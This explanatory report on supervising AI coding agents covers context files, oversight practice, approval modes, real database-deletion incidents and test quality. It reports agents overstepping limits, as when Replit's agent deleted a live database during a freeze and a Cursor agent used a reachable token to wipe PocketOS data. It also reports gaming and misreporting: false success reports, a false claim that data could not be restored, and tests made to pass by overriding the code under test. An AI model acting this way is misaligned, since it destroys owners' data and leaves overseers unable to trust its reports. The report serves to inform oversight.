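In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories. Typical lengths ranged from about 335 words for Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot. The researchers sorted the contents of 332 files by hand. Most of these covered testing (76 per cent), coding details and style (71 per cent), the structure of the system (68 per cent), and how to build and run it (63 per cent). Only 15 per cent covered security, and a similar share covered performance.

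Much of this is information that an agent could find by reading the repository. Ghimire and Damian summarise studies of rules for Cursor and similar code editors that show the same tendency. In one, more than 12,000 Cursor rule files dealt mainly with code quality, project structure and maintainability. In another, 99 practitioners rated rules about the system's structure as highly important, yet the 7,310 rules collected were mostly about workflow and formatting. Developers mainly changed their rules to correct an AI error, usually by adding something the assistant must not do. A survey of popular repositories found that 74 per cent of instructions to agents came without a reason. Files like these often leave out the past decision behind an instruction.

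Studies differ on how often developers update instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had edited about 60 to 67 per cent of the files, typically adding far more words than they removed. But Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which nearly three quarters of the files had never changed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues took their public repositories from a list of projects that already received contributions from agents, and the maintainers of those projects probably had more reason to keep the files up to date.

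Ghimire and Damian checked 3,602 context files against the code they describe. They estimate that 2.2 per cent of references to files and folders were wrong, compared with 3.5 per cent in the projects' README files, which are written for people. Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were less reliable. These rules describe the structure the team wants, and the existing code already broke 33 of the 184 (18 per cent) on the day a developer wrote them. Nearly all of those 33 stayed broken.

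### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu tested how agents handle an outdated context file. They built 40 small Python projects in which all the existing code followed one convention and the context file required another. In one project, the code recorded its messages with a logging tool, but the file required `print`. Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project. The new code followed the file in 90.1 per cent of choices.

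Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex rarely mentioned it. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text enter the context window. The scaffold presents the context file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a malicious sentence hidden in a web page or a file cannot take over the agent. As a result, models also rank an outdated line in a context file above the code.

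Adding one sentence to the user's personal instructions reversed the result. Under the new sentence, existing code took priority over documentation and the agent had to report every conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent, and the rewriting stopped.

The sentence worked so well partly because the code was always right in this experiment. It could do harm where a rule is newer than the code. If a team writes "use `read_money` for all new amounts" while fifty older pages still do the conversion themselves, an agent that follows the code would copy the old pattern. The 33 broken rules that Ghimire and Damian found may be cases of this. A safer version would ask the agent to report the conflict and wait for an answer, or the team could mark rules that apply only to new code.

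### Whether context files help

Four experiments in 2026 compared agents with and without written guidance about a project. They are the one by Gloaguen and colleagues; Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*; Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*; and Shepard and Albrecht (2026), *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*.

| Experiment | Tasks and agents | Tasks solved | Time or cost |
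|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 small changes in 10 repositories; Codex | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%, output tokens down 16.6% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138 tasks in 12 repositories; Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code | Up 2.4 points with developers' files, down 2 points with generated files; neither significant | Cost up by as much as 19% with developers' files, and by 23% on average with generated ones |
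| Khatri | 17 tasks in 3 repositories; Claude Code and Codex | No detectable change | Mostly unchanged |
| Shepard and Albrecht | Standard set of bug reports from 12 repositories; a small downloadable model | Up from 25.5% to 33.0% | Same limit of 200 steps in every condition |

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Lulla and colleagues measured speed and checked only a sample of 50 results for obvious failures, so their agents could have finished sooner without solving more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* is the best-known negative result. The abstract of an earlier version reported that context files tend to reduce success, but in the revised paper the differences in success with and without a file are too small to rule out chance.

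The conflicting results on effort are harder to explain, since both Lulla and Gloaguen used Codex with closely related models. Lulla and colleagues chose files that described the project, its structure and its conventions, and they used code changes of at most 100 lines. Gloaguen and colleagues did not filter the files this way, and found that agents followed the instructions in them and so did more testing and searching. That extra work costs money whether or not it is useful. Differences between the repositories probably explain much of the gap, but nobody has run both sets of tasks under the same conditions.

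The cause of Shepard and Albrecht's gains is clearer. They limited their model to a window of 16,000 tokens, which it could easily fill before finding the right file. Their guidance was also unusual, because a model had invented practice bugs for each repository, tried to fix them, and revised the guidance wherever the attempts failed. With this guidance, the agent produced a testable change for 14.5 percentage points more of the bug reports, but a given change was no more likely to be correct than without it. A generic description of the repository raised the success rate only to 28.3 per cent. Gloaguen and colleagues, whose agents had far larger windows, found that overviews did not help agents reach a relevant file any sooner.

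Khatri examined tasks that agents had nearly solved and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. The experiment was too small to settle this, since it had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement. Some of the failures may also have another explanation. In one, the agent retried a request after a login had expired, while the project's developers wanted the login renewed beforehand. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but it could equally be a preference that nobody had told the agent about.

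All these experiments also leave out much of the knowledge that context files are supposed to supply. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, because many of the original descriptions were too vague to test. Lulla and colleagues generated their descriptions from the finished change. Both gave the agent an account of users' needs that a developer would normally have to work out and write down. The tests checked only what the code did, so an agent that ignored an unwritten rule about structure could still pass. The results are therefore good evidence against overviews and generic advice, but weak evidence against writing down facts that are missing from both the code and the request.

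The context file in one of Khatri's repositories gave a useful warning of this sort, that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per run, compared with 3.7 without it, and took about a quarter less time. The comparison covers only five tasks, so it is an illustration rather than a firm result. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to specific instructions that the repository does not already contain.

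### What larger windows and better models have changed

Unread code has become less of a problem. Agents with large windows reached at least one of the right files in 97 per cent of the tasks set by Gloaguen and colleagues, and the clearest gain from guidance came when researchers deliberately kept the window small. But agents can still miss a function they should reuse, as the duplicate `read_money` shows. Gloaguen and colleagues did not count files like the one containing the original function, because a correct solution would call the function without changing it. No window in common use holds three million tokens, so the agent still depends on its search.

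Larger windows also postpone the loss of instructions, since a session that fits needs no compaction. Better models have not solved the problem. In earlier work by Woolford and Suzuki, a strong hosted model, GPT-6.1 Sol, retained facts and commitments almost as well with an ordinary summary as with their own method. But when they repeated the copy-function experiment with GPT-6.1 Terra, another hosted model, it abandoned the plan in all 20 runs with the default summary and kept to it in 14 of 20 with a version of their method. Instructions can also fade while still in the window, and McMillan saw the same downward trend in Claude Opus 4.6 as in the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Both Claude models are from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

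Neither change gives the assistant knowledge that nobody has written down. A better model can infer more from the code and, like Claude Code in Xu and Wu's experiment, point out where two sources conflict. But it cannot tell from the code which source the team now prefers, or where a charity's donors live. Developers who know a project well have this knowledge without noticing it, which is one suggested reason AI tools slowed experienced developers in METR's first trial.

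Developers' corrections are a good way to find missing context. When a developer has to correct an agent twice on the same point, that point probably belongs in the context file, together with the reason. For example, a charity's file might include "Accept decimal commas, because a third of our donors live in Germany and France", which takes up about twenty tokens. If the charity later closes its German branch, anyone who reads that line can see that the rule should be reviewed.

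## Planning, watching and correcting the work

Even with good project context, an agent can misread a request or stray from it. A developer can prevent or correct these errors at four points: before assigning any task, while planning the task, while the agent runs, and after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in June 2026, describes the work at each point, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, 13 had programmed for seven years or more, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer asked what participants did before, during and after a run, so the division into four points partly reflects the questions.

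### What developers do before, during and after a run

Developers can control an agent in advance by setting limits and standing instructions that apply to every task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised the project's context file. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked. Another team had set up one participant's agent, and the participant thought that team had probably chosen the model too.

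In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent writes code. When an agent's plan kept missing the point, one participant wrote the central piece of code by hand and gave it to the agent as a starting point. Others split a task into pieces that they could test separately. Knowing how much to spell out is the hard part. One participant imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. In this example, the agent writes a program for exactly that trip, but the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop. Spelling everything out also takes effort, which at some point outweighs the benefit of using an agent.

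Only a few participants monitored the agent during a run, by skimming its log or taking an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, probably because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Those who did read it could not fully rely on it, and one participant estimated that the agent's explanation of its actions was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Correcting an agent mid-run worked poorly, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

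Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One opened the list of changed lines and checked the most important parts before the details. Another approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a throwaway demonstration. Reviewing code that somebody else wrote is slow, and one participant spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also means more code to review, since the agent may have changed other places while fixing the fault.

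To save time, participants read the agent's plan instead of its code, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed the changes, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Reading the plan works only if the agent follows it, and in the copy-function session the agent stopped doing so after compaction. Code that passes its tests may still fail on cases the tests leave out, such as decimal commas. Skimming can reveal a function that nobody needs, but a wrong calculation inside a needed function is easy to miss.

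Trusting the assistant on unfamiliar subjects is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the developer cannot tell when it fails. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but two models trained on the same public code may make the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. They did not count the faults that developers missed, so the interviews cannot show which shortcuts are safe.

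### Sheridan's model of supervision and its revision

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the standard account of how people supervise automated machines. It has five stages: the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome. The supervisor may return to teaching after an intervention, and uses the lessons learned to make the next plan.

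Park and colleagues examined how well this account fits coding agents. After each of their 19 participants had worked with an agent, the researchers explained Sheridan's model and asked the participant to draw a diagram of their own supervision. The researchers built a new model from the first eight participants, then removed one stage and added one loop after comparing it with each of the other 11. The final model has seven stages.

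| Sheridan's stage | Stages with a coding agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, with the first round of teaching | Plan | A plan in ordinary language already serves as the instruction |
| Monitor | Monitor, wait, review | The developer can leave during a run, and checks the finished work separately |
| Intervene, with later rounds of teaching | Teach, manual fix | The developer either explains the correction or makes it by hand |
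| Learn | Update assets | Lessons go into files that guide later work, as well as into the supervisor's memory |

Review is a separate stage because the agent works out much of the method itself, whereas Sheridan's machines carried out goals or instructions that people had specified. A written plan leaves gaps that the agent fills by guessing, and one participant said the guesses became visible only in review. Another said they monitored the agent by reading occasionally between other jobs, and stopped it if something seemed badly wrong.

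The researchers acknowledge that showing participants Sheridan's model first may have influenced what they drew. The similarity between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than the participants' additions, which Sheridan's model did not include.

### One task in seven stages

Suppose the charity wants to let donors cancel a monthly donation on its website. When planning, the developer writes down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions, following a formula that one observed participant used. The situation is that donors currently have to phone the office. The success criterion is that a test confirms the system takes no payment after a cancellation. The caution is that the agent must keep all records of past donations, because the finance officer needs them.

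The developer then prompts the agent for anything still unclear, and it returns a question about what should happen to a payment the bank is already processing. The finance officer says such a payment has to go through, so the developer adds this to the plan, along with a notice to the donor.

The developer watches the agent for the first few minutes. The agent opens the files for monthly payments and writes the test, which looks right, so the developer plans another task while it continues. If the agent had started replacing the whole payment system, the developer would have stopped it and gone back to the plan.

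During review, the developer runs the tests, reads the changed lines, and cancels a made-up donation on a private copy of the site. The payments stop, but the donor gets no confirmation email, and the button is labelled "Terminate subscription", which sounds wrong for a charity.

The plan never mentioned an email, so the developer explains to the agent what was missing and has it add one. Changing the words on the button takes a few seconds, so the developer does that by hand. After both corrections, the developer reviews the work again. The agent may have changed code that the developer had already checked, so the second review covers all the newly changed lines as well as the email.

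Finally, the developer updates the assets by adding a line to the context file: "Email donors about any change to their payments, because they phone the office if they hear nothing." The developer then doesn't need to include this instruction in the plan for the next payment feature.

### What developers discuss on Reddit

A 40-minute session cannot show how supervision works over weeks, so Park and colleagues also analysed Reddit discussions. They collected 41,757 posts from 17 May to 17 August 2026 in forums for Claude Code users, Codex users, and developers with at least three years of experience. After removing deleted posts, posts without comments, and categories such as humour and news, they had 11,471.

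A language model then removed posts that had nothing to do with using AI in software development, which left 5,041. It read the full discussion under each remaining post and marked passages about any of the seven stages. The researchers ranked the discussions by the number of marked passages and took the top 100, or 103 with ties. They dropped one that mainly promoted a product, leaving 102 discussions with 12,912 comments.

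This ranking favours long discussions among people who enjoy talking about their methods, and only six of the 102 came from the forum for experienced developers. The analysis can therefore show that a problem or practice exists, but not how common it is. The researchers identified 1,114 relevant passages by hand in a random sample of 30 discussions. About a third concerned review (366), followed by updating assets (230) and planning (204). Only 73 concerned monitoring, which is consistent with how seldom the interviewed developers watched an agent work.

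Three demands on developers came up at several stages: keeping the agent's work in line with what they intended, holding the code to a higher standard than merely working, and continuing to understand code they did not write. Posters described agents that changed the success criteria or added work nobody had requested. Correcting an agent did not always help, because over a long session it could build each fix on its own earlier assumptions. One poster complained of code that was repetitive and "overly defensive", meaning full of precautions against unlikely errors. To keep understanding the code, some developers read it and questioned the agent while it was working.

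Developers met these demands with three strategies. Many began by putting more effort into the plan. They listed things the agent must not do, named the files it was allowed to change, or had it interview them until nothing was unclear. One developer recommended defining in advance when the work would be finished: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes." Others asked a second model to criticise the plan.

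Some developers also shared supervision with other agents and programs. Some had a model from a different company review the code because they expected it to miss different problems. One ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. Others used hooks, small programs that the scaffold runs at fixed points, for example to run the relevant test after every edit. One developer wrote, "A hook is code; it fires every time." Hooks therefore avoid the fading that McMillan measured with written instructions, but they can enforce only rules that a program can check.

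The remaining strategy was to make repeated corrections reusable. One developer kept a file of the agent's past mistakes. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that detects the problem before each commit.

Some posters said that a good plan let agents run for days or finish in one pass. Nobody has tested these claims, and Park and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether more planning reduces later corrections.

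### Approving steps, checking at milestones or reviewing the result

During a run, a developer can approve every action, check at chosen milestones, or wait for the finished result. These choices require very different amounts of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four user prompts, each leading to around ten agent actions. The table applies the three choices to a session of 40 actions.

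| Choice | Decisions for the developer | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Up to 40 | A harmful command, before it runs | Attention fades, and a single action reveals little about the overall direction |
| Check at milestones | Perhaps 3: the plan, any step that touches live data, and the finished change | Hours of work in the wrong direction | Someone has to choose the right milestones beforehand |
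| Review only the result | 1 | The release of faults that are visible in the finished change | It comes too late to stop damage during the run |

Developers seem to prefer coding agents that check in at milestones. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Respondents' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13) and losing their own understanding of the codebase (12). The paper also cites an experiment with 48 people in which 81 per cent preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. Both samples are small, and neither result shows that milestones catch more faults.

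A milestone also needs something to enforce it. In a small test, Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code a context file with instructions to ask before adding public functions or changing a function's inputs. A language model acting as judge found four edits that required a question, and Claude Code asked about two of them. The researchers' own agent, Hedwig, learns when to ask from a developer's past approvals and refusals, and the program around the model enforces the pause. Hedwig asked about all four edits, plus two that did not require a question. This was one run on two tasks with an invented approval history, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure its extent.

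Usage data show that developers move away from approving every action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.

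Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more relaxed from the start.

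People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Agents most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). On the most complex tasks, agents stopped to ask more often than people interrupted them. Waiting for an agent to ask is still risky, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may not recognise that it needs to.

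The best evidence against asking users to approve every action comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans. Most single actions are harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with, so the gap does not prove that users were careless. To test attention, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

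An automated check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6 per cent).

The experiment probably makes human approval look worse than it is. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own code or customers were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and published the figures to explain a new default, under which the automated check replaces most permission requests. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Even with the automated check, about one dangerous command in nine got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

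Developers already concentrate on the decisions where their judgement matters most. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, according to a model that classified each decision. A sensible default is to check the plan and the finished change, and to require permission in between only for irreversible actions. A developer who gets one or two permission requests a day, instead of dozens, is more likely to read them.

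### The Replit agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the agent deleted the application's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

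According to SaaStr's later account, Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context window, and nothing in the system prevented the agent from changing the data. Development and the live application shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so a command that would have been harmless on a test copy destroyed real records.

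The missing check was a technical barrier set up beforehand. Reviewing the work afterwards can't prevent a deletion, and a person monitoring the run would have had to react before the command finished. A permission request might have helped, but the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that many people would have approved it. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if nobody is paying attention and the model ignores an instruction.

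When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated the explanation that it had "panicked" after getting empty results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation like any other text, by predicting what fits the conversation. The same agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. Lemkin later told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

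Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. The separation addresses the cause most directly. Replit now says in its documentation that development changes made after an application is published do not directly modify live data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, since the agent can change code again as soon as the user leaves it.

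Separating the test and live databases is not enough if the agent can still reach the live one. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had access to a token, a kind of password for programs, that also gave access to the live system. The hosting company's interface accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the backups were deleted too because they were on the same storage volume. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

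The charity could protect itself similarly by letting the agent build the cancellation page on a database of made-up donors. It should keep the live system's passwords where the agent can't read them, and the backups in an account those passwords can't open. Someone should also practise restoring a backup before the charity needs one.

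## Checking that the code is correct

Restricting an agent's access protects live data but does not make the code correct. The agent's closing summary is weak evidence of correctness because it can misdescribe the work even when the task has succeeded, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had nine leading models work through 69 long programming tasks. When agents failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

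Developers therefore need checks that do not rely on the agent's account of its work. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Static analysis searches code for likely faults without running it. Developers can also run tests, read the changed lines or try out the program.

### Kinds of error and the checks that find them

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the errors developers complain about. It covers 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used a language model to find the points where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and the model found 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 per cent of them genuine.

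In 38 per cent of these cases the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27 per cent it had misread the request. It had misreported its own work in 23 per cent and written faulty code in 18 per cent. A case could belong to more than one group. The study counts only errors that a developer noticed and mentioned in the chat, so it misses faults that were discovered weeks later, and faulty code is probably more common than the 18 per cent recorded.

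The table sorts errors by how they show themselves, since that determines which check can find them.

| Error | Check that finds it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | Compiler, static analysis, or running the code | In languages such as Python, running the code misses a fault in any line that the run never reaches |
| A call to a function or package that does not exist | Compiler, static analysis, or installing the package | A package that exists but does something else |
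| Code that runs but misreads the request | Trying the program, or tests written from the request | Cases that nobody thought to try |
| Code that passes its tests but breaks a project rule | Reading the changes, plus static analysis for simple rules | Rules that the reader does not know |
| Code that works but is hard to maintain | Reading the changes, plus automatic measures of complexity | Problems that show only in comparison with the rest of the codebase |

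Some code that does not run still reaches shared code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, without defining it. Python does not look up a name until it reaches the line that uses it, so the script failed only at that point. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In another project, Firecrawl, the agent Devin wrote code that passed on a value called `cache`, which did not exist, and the correction came 42 days later. Static analysis can report an undefined name in seconds without running the code.

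A related fault is that models sometimes invent plausible names for packages, which are published code that other programs can install and use. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then looked up the packages they named in the official Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. Each model answered once, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another, so fewer of these mistakes should survive to the end of an agent's session. Even a package that installs successfully may be unsafe, because an attacker may have registered the invented name.

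A compiler cannot detect that a working program does something the developer didn't want. Tang and colleagues traced 44 per cent of misread requests to a gap in the developer's instructions. In one session, the developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. Anybody who opens that page will notice the mistake, but a misreading that affects only certain donors or dates can stay hidden until someone tests one of those cases.

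Broken project rules are harder to detect, because tests that examine only the end result miss changes nobody requested. One developer asked for a minimal change to let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full database migration procedure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of runs on file-management tasks, and that they created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79 per cent of runs. These are the worst results across several agents and kinds of task, so typical rates are lower. Developers can quickly spot such changes in a pull request's list of changed files.

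Code that is hard to maintain causes no immediate failure. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage that loads a data file and ignores any error in doing so. The program works while the file is intact, but if the file is damaged, it runs without the data and gives no error message to help whoever investigates. Liu and colleagues found that the project corrected this within hours. A reader can spot an ignored error in the changed lines, but may miss a duplicate such as the second `read_money`.

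### Tests that share the agent's misunderstanding

Some developers rely on tests so heavily that they stop reading the code. One participant in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* argued that nobody would need to look at generated code if people took full responsibility for the test cases and made sure these captured what they wanted. People often don't meet this condition, because the agent usually writes the tests as well as the code.

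Suppose the charity asks for this: "Send a tax receipt to every donor who gives 300 euros or more in a year." The agent writes a function that receives a donor's donations for the year, and a test for it:

```
def needs_receipt(donations):
    return any(amount >= 300 for amount in donations)

def test_needs_receipt():
    assert needs_receipt([350])
    assert not needs_receipt([200, 200])
```

The function checks whether any single donation reaches 300 euros, but the request was about the total for the year. A donor who gives 200 euros twice should get a receipt. The last line of the test requires the opposite, so the test passes. If a colleague later corrects the function to add up the donations, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake. A test written from the request might use a donor who gives 30 euros a month:

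`assert needs_receipt([30] * 12)`

This one fails on the agent's code and exposes the error.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty functions from open-source Java projects and for the corrected versions. When the models were given the corrected code, 8.5 per cent of their tests would have exposed the fault, compared with 3.0 per cent when they were given the faulty code. The share of tests that required the faulty behaviour, like the last line of the charity's test, rose from 0.5 per cent with the corrected code to 3.8 per cent with the faulty code. The models that wrote the most fault-finding tests from correct code also wrote the most misleading tests from faulty code, so using a more capable model does not solve the problem.

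A developer who already had the corrected code would not need the test, so the researchers also tried a practical remedy. A model first described what the function was meant to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. These tests exposed 73 of the 318 faults on average, compared with 45 before. When the model could also see the faulty code, its tests exposed only 52.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found much the same with Python exercises and five mostly small models. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the faulty code caught about 14 per cent of the faults. Tests written in a new session containing only the task description caught 25 per cent. The counts from Zhao and colleagues work out at 14 and 23 per cent, though their study used a different language and method.

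Both pairs of figures are low partly because the faults were difficult. Konstantinou and colleagues discarded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each exercise. Zhao and colleagues used bugs that developers of real projects had missed. The two experiments are therefore good evidence that tests lose much of their value when the model has seen the faulty code, but they do not show what share of everyday faults tests catch.

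Teams often judge tests by coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. The charity's test has full coverage because it runs the function's only line. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average coverage was above 95 per cent in both kinds of session, but one kind found far more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when asked to question and revise them, and 4,374 from the task description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage measured on faulty code may be a poor indicator of whether the tests will find the fault.

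A test can also pass without running the real code. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40 to 50 per cent of generated tests were usable. When a test was broken, models sometimes wrote new code intended to override part of the program under test instead of repairing the test. A developer who sees only that the tests passed cannot tell that this has happened.

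Developers can limit these problems by writing down a few expected results before the agent starts. If the agent must write the tests, it is better to have it do so in a new session that has the request but not the code. The developer can then read the expected values, which takes much less time than reading the whole change. A finance officer who cannot program could still object to the charity's test, which expects no receipt for two donations of 200 euros.

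### How many faults escape

A simple calculation shows why the quality of tests matters more as agents write more code. Let f be the share of changes that are faulty, and c the share of those faulty changes that the tests catch. If the tests never reject a correct change, the share of passing changes that are still faulty is

f × (1 − c) / (1 − f × c)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the tests catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones. The tests stop 160 changes and let 840 pass, of which 40, or 4.8 per cent, are faulty. If shared misunderstandings cut the catch rate to 40 per cent, 920 changes pass and 120 of them, or 13 per cent, are faulty. The starting numbers are invented, but a fall of about half in the catch rate is in line with the two experiments on test writing.

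These percentages stay the same however much code a team produces. The number of faults that reach users does not:

| | 100 changes a month | 300 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 20 | 60 |
| Escaped faults if tests catch 80 per cent | 4 | 12 |
| Escaped faults if tests catch 40 per cent | 12 | 36 |

A team that triples its output with equally good tests lets three times as many faults escape. If it also lets the agent write tests based on the same misunderstandings as its code, the number of escaped faults rises from 4 to 36 a month. To keep that number at 4 while producing 300 changes, the team would have to reduce the share of faulty changes from 20 to 6.7 per cent, or catch 93 per cent of faults instead of 80 per cent.

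A second check helps if it finds faults that the tests miss. A reviewer who notices half of them would halve every number in the last two rows. But a reviewer will find fewer if they read less carefully because the tests pass, or if they misunderstood the request in the same way as the agent. The calculation also counts every fault equally, although a misspelt label matters far less than a wrong charge to a donor.

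### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

Even tests that people wrote independently can miss a lot. METR (2026) examined this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what joins a project's shared code, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and either accepted each one or requested revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

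The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with past decisions, so a rejection does not prove that a change is faulty. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate scores 50 per cent.

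After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of those changes did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

The comparison disadvantaged the models because each had a single attempt and could not revise its work in response to the reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the objections. But the comparison also favored the models, because the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests. The original human solutions also changed only about 17 lines on average, far fewer than an agent may now change in an afternoon. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, the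 most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody has repeated the study with the models of late 2026.

### Defects and maintainability in real projects

Repository-mining studies show what happens after AI-generated code joins a project. Liu and colleagues analysed 302,579 commits labelled as coming from one of five assistants, in 6,299 public repositories, up to March 2026. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit and attributed new problems on the changed lines to the assistant. About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem. Two researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that 86 per cent were real.

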